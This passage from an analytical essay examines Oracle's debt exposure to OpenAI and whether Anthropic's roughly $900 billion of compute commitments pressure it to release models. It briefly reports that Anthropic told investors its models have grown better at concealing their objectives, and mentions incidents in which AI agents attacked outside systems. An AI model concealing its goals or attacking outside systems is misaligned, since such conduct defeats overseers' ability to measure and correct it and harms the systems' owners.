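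Oracle has much less flexibility. It told investors in December 2025 that its new data centre leases generally ran for 15 to 19 years, whereas OpenAI's contract covers about five. If OpenAI leaves or doesn't renew, Oracle must find another tenant or pay for empty buildings. By Dubitsky's count, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the $664 billion of future revenue that Oracle has under contract.

Oracle has also borrowed heavily. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), a Chinese financial report, puts Oracle's total debt at $125.3 billion, not including $288 billion of data centre leases that have not yet begun. Dubitsky puts the debt at $135 billion. Capital expenditure reached $28.5 billion in the quarter to August, and free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. Management doesn't expect free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of fiscal 2028.

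The price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, reflects how risky the market considers this debt. Dubitsky puts the price for Oracle at less than 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in November 2025. By July 2026 it was 198, and the rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to one notch above junk, 赵 reports in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. On 4 December the price reached a record 384.87, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

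At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $385,000 a year. Traders usually assume that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, so the price implies an annual default risk of about

0.0385 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 6.4%,

or 27% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for bearing it. Still, the increase is very large, and the December record came on the day that news broke of OpenAI missing its revenue target. Investors in Oracle's debt are now partly betting on OpenAI.

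### Could the project become too big to fail?

Some critics think Stargate's size creates lock-in. If enough lenders, suppliers and jobs depend on the project, a government may feel obliged to rescue it, and expecting a rescue makes further spending attractive.

Suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion project with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of loans. The project has an even chance of being worth $16 billion or $2 billion, so it shouldn't be built, because its average value is only $9 billion. Ignoring interest, lenders who expect to get only $2 billion back in the bad case would need all $16 billion in the good case, which would leave the owners with nothing. But if lenders expect the government to cover their losses, they will accept repayment of just the $9 billion they lent. The owners then have an even chance of keeping $7 billion, which is worth $3.5 billion on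 average, for a stake of $1 billion. In the bad case, taxpayers pay the lenders the missing $7 billion.

The owners in this example are making a good bet with other people's money, not committing the sunk cost fallacy. If larger projects are more likely to be rescued, the owners have a reason to make theirs larger, which would look a lot like escalation from the outside.

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could provide a "backstop" to help finance AI infrastructure. Within hours, Friar withdrew the word and said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments. Altman wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But in October OpenAI had asked the White House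 to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres. A tax credit subsidises construction whether or not the project succeeds, but it does not commit the government to rescue the company if the project fails.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading AI developer failed, others would take its place. The data centres would survive too, since a bankrupt tenant leaves the buildings and chips behind. That weakens the case for saving OpenAI but does less to ease worries about the lenders. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's January 2026 meeting, some officials saw potential risks to financial stability in the AI sector's high share prices, concentration in a few firms and growing use of debt, though they were not offering a rescue.

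Oracle's swap prices are the best evidence so far against the argument. Insurance against an Oracle default has become more than six times as expensive in about a year, and it would be cheap if investors were confident that the government would protect Oracle's lenders. A government might still step in during a crisis, as governments have for banks, but few people seem to be lending to Oracle on that assumption.

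### OpenAI under the three tests

Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are secret, so it is hard to tell how much spending it is free to cancel. Its July plan exceeded the signed contracts by about $126 billion, but the comparison is rough because some contracts may run past 2030 and the tracker counts data centre leases separately. The Ohio agreement is more informative because OpenAI made it in August 2026, well after critics had begun to question whether it could pay for its earlier promises, and the earlier contracts can't explain a new one.

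OpenAI's forecasts were improving at the time. Stan reports that between May and July its projected cash burn through 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion, partly because partners finance so much of the construction. The company also expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. These forecasts would justify a larger plan if they were honest and reasonable, but they are weak evidence that the plan was sound because OpenAI made them itself.

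OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites. This was partly because the model GPT-6.2 was poorly received. OpenAI replied that its business revenue run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly. Two flat months are weak evidence about demand in 2030. But if the shortfall lasts and OpenAI still signs contracts for more optional capacity, escalation will be a much better explanation for its spending than it is now.

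Altman has led OpenAI throughout, so no new chief executive has reviewed the plan. New investors can partly fill that role. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the amount and its target valuation. This suggests that new investors are less optimistic than the company, though they may be objecting to the share price rather than the data centres.

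### Oracle under the three tests

Contracts explain far more of Oracle's spending. It has promised capacity to OpenAI and signed leases that it may be unable to end, so new, unbiased managers would probably finish most of the sites. These contracts don't explain why Oracle chose to take on such long obligations for one unprofitable customer. Expected returns could explain that choice, and so could competition, since the contract gave Oracle a chance to catch up with much larger cloud companies. If the choice was a mistake, sunk costs had little to do with it, because Oracle made the mistake at the start.

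Oracle's heavy spending after the July downgrade resembles escalation, but much of the money went towards meeting earlier promises, and in September Oracle was trying to postpone rent. Both facts are consistent with a company that is short of cash and can't get out of its commitments. New leases without a firm customer would be a clearer sign of bias.

Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia replaced Safra Catz as Oracle's chief executive in September 2025. This is a poor test of what a newcomer would do, because Magouyrk had been running the cloud business that won the OpenAI contract, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder and largest shareholder, stayed on as chairman and chief technology officer.

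## Anthropic's compute commitments and the pressure to release models

Oracle's contracts oblige it to keep paying for data centres. Some people who worry about AI safety think such contracts also push AI developers to keep releasing stronger models, even ones the developers have doubts about. Anthropic develops the Claude models and is a close rival of OpenAI. It is a good test case because it says it is willing to slow down for safety, and because it had to publish its compute commitments before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

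### The argument from fixed bills

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer signs contracts for compute years in advance and owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity.
2. It can pay only if its revenue grows quickly.
3. Its revenue will grow only if its models keep up with competitors' models.
4. Delaying a release or pausing training therefore threatens its ability to pay, which makes its leaders more reluctant to do either.

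The pressure to release models does not involve the sunk cost fallacy, because Anthropic has committed to the compute payments but not yet made them. Any mistake was in signing contracts that made caution so expensive.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, adds that a pause could put Anthropic in conflict with its main compute suppliers, some of which are also among its largest investors. Anthropic's need for delays may also be growing. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment (how closely they behave as people intend). If so, Anthropic may need longer to test each model just as waiting becomes more expensive.

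### What Anthropic owes

Reports give several totals for Anthropic's commitments, which differ in date and in what they count.

| Date (2026) | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | At least $475bn | Future purchases of cloud computing |
| 26 October | Up to $750bn | Cloud computing plus chip leases |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | All purchase and lease commitments |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | The same, updated |

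The October figures come from Anthropic's first public share prospectus, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). The November totals include agreements signed after 30 September and leases that have not begun, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of the increase since October may therefore reflect new deals. The totals leave out another $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

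The payments run until 2045. The periods below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and the averages assume even payments within each period.

| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | About $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | About $30bn |

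The annual bill rises by about two-thirds after the first year.

### Who can walk away

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments come with termination rights or unmet conditions, but only about $4.3 billion of that is due in the next twelve months. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that some of the conditions concern the suppliers, which may fail to get financing, sites or permits. Anthropic can't choose to exit on those grounds. It also owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses, with some exceptions.

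Anthropic's contract with SpaceX looks more flexible. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports SpaceX's disclosure that Anthropic is paying it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. This seems inconsistent with the $4.3 billion figure, since the contract costs $15 billion a year. The companies may have changed the terms since then, or Anthropic may have counted the contract differently.

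Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily. Many of their contracts let them cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, and usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, just over 1% of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers. Anthropic in effect endorses the argument's second step in its prospectus, where it writes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

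The third step also has some support. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within about two weeks, the model accounted for 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expenses platform, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Some investors told Reuters that large companies take much longer to change suppliers. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% that quarter, though Astra was available for only the last month of it.

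### A year without a new model

Suppose Anthropic releases no new model between October 2026 and September 2027, and its revenue stays at the third quarter's $17 billion a quarter.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on hand, as reported in October | $131bn |
| Raised by selling shares in November | +$81bn |
| Revenue over the year | +$68bn |
| Compute and infrastructure commitments due | −$71bn |
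| Other costs | −$30bn |
| Cash left after a year | $179bn |

The first figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the second from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The calculation assumes that:

- Anthropic pays every commitment in full and buys no further compute.
- Customers pay promptly.
- Nothing falls due under the agreements without a fixed price.
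- Anthropic neither borrows nor raises more money, and share-sale fees, taxes and interest are small enough to ignore.

The $30 billion for salaries and other costs is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter, including compute, were about $17.5 billion, an annual rate of $70 billion. Adding all $70 billion to the committed payments would still leave $139 billion, even though it would count much of the compute twice.

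Assuming flat revenue may be optimistic if competitors keep releasing better models. But even with no revenue, Anthropic would have about $111 billion after a year, and in practice it would keep earning revenue from its existing models. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and only $2.4 billion on serving customers, so a pause in training would free a lot of capacity. Anthropic could use that capacity to serve more customers or, if its contracts allow, resell it while compute is scarce.

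In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the consultant Sharma (2026) proposes that boards, before approving a launch, "fund the pause" by modelling the cost of a shorter delay of 90 days. Anthropic's commitments over 90 days come to about $17 billion, less than a tenth of its cash.

A long plateau would be much more dangerous. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would lose about $79 billion a year in cash once its higher payments began in October 2027, and it would run out around the end of 2029. To break even then, it would need revenue of about $147 billion a year, a little over twice its current rate. Two more quarters of 47% growth would bring revenue almost to that level, and the company has projected $190 to $200 billion for 2028.

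Compute bills alone can't force Anthropic to release a model next year that it considers unsafe. They could still influence its leaders earlier, because investors who expect rapid growth may sell when growth stops, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money later.

### Evidence that pressure has changed decisions

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The original 2023 policy implied that Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion that month and argues that investors' expectations of growth made a pause by one company unrealistic.

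The timing doesn't prove that money caused the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His explanation could be sincere, since a pause by the most careful developer might leave less careful ones in the lead. The 2023 policy already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. The company was then worth about $4 billion, far too little to support its present contracts, so its worries about competition came before its largest bills. Those bills may still have made Anthropic more willing to use the policy's revision clause.

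On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but said that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination across the industry. A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra before its share sale.

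That looks awkward for Amodei, but Reuters' sources mostly described competition and investors' growing interest in profits. One also said that Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of its decision. The pressure for profits comes partly from the need to cover compute bills, but a company without long-term contracts would also have wanted to answer Astra.

### Evidence of restraint

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, giving up sales to everyone else, at least for a while. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that by June about 200 vetted organisations had access and the restriction had become a selling point. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. The episode shows that Anthropic would delay a general release by about two months,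 but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay that lost it customers.

Amodei has also said that Anthropic deliberately limits how much compute it buys. At a conference in December 2025, he said the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and could be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects actual demand to exceed about nine times in ten.

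Anthropic's later results fit that account fairly well. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on extra short-term computing costs and accounting charges. A company that had ordered too much in advance would have needed less short-term compute. However, Amodei spoke before much of the growth in revenue and commitments, and a 10th-percentile forecast isn't cautious if the forecasts behind it are too optimistic.

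The best evidence of restraint came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from other work to projects including alignment, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that it postponed some product launches.

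About $8 billion of commitments fall due in an average six weeks of the coming year. The delay costs much less than that because Anthropic can use the compute for other work. It is still a real cost in a close race, and Anthropic accepted it despite commitments of $900.9 billion. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect a model from theft. This may be partly the same delay.

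In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The November decision counts against that conclusion, but a six-week delay by a company that has just raised $81 billion is weak evidence of what it would do when short of cash.

### Would a joint slowdown remove the pressure?

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, expressed support for the essay.

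Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines legislation that, according to Ortutay, would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI.

An effective agreement would weaken the argument's third step, because customers would have fewer opportunities to switch to a better model. Amodei similarly writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Anthropic also has a self-interested reason to favor coordination, since it was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, as Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Developers outside the agreement, including the Chinese companies whose models anyone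 can download, could still compete.

Anthropic would still owe its compute bills if developers agreed to slow down together. The bills could even become harder to pay, because several developers would have spare training capacity at once and its resale price would probably fall. OpenAI also has large commitments, and a developer running short of cash would have a strong reason to leave the agreement or quietly break it. Legislation might help more than a voluntary agreement, because a government order could excuse or postpone payments under some contracts.

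Coordination would probably still reduce the pressure considerably. Anthropic can survive a year of flat revenue, and more businesses could adopt existing models even under a shared limit on capabilities. The agreement would become much harder to sustain if revenue stayed flat into 2028 or 2029.

### Signs of escalation

The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for compute, but not to train or release any particular model. Anthropic also chose to sign further compute agreements after 30 September, more than two weeks after Amodei's call to slow down. Customer demand is enough to explain these agreements, since the company had been buying expensive short-term capacity. But each new take-or-pay contract makes a future delay more expensive, so a company that expects to need delays has a reason to sign fewer contracts.

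Anthropic's response to bad news provides little evidence of escalation. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 145% to 47% and its operating profit became a loss, but 47% growth in three months does not suggest failing demand. After safety incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems, Amodei called for slower progress and later delayed the next training run.

Amodei co-founded Anthropic and still runs it, so no successor has reconsidered its plans. The people who bought its shares in November were closer to a successor's position because they had no earlier decision to defend. They could read about the $900.9 billion in the prospectus and still paid $83 a share, which suggests that outsiders also expect the compute to pay for itself. It doesn't show that the company will be free to put safety first, because even a new chief executive with no attachment to past decisions would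 inherit the same bills.
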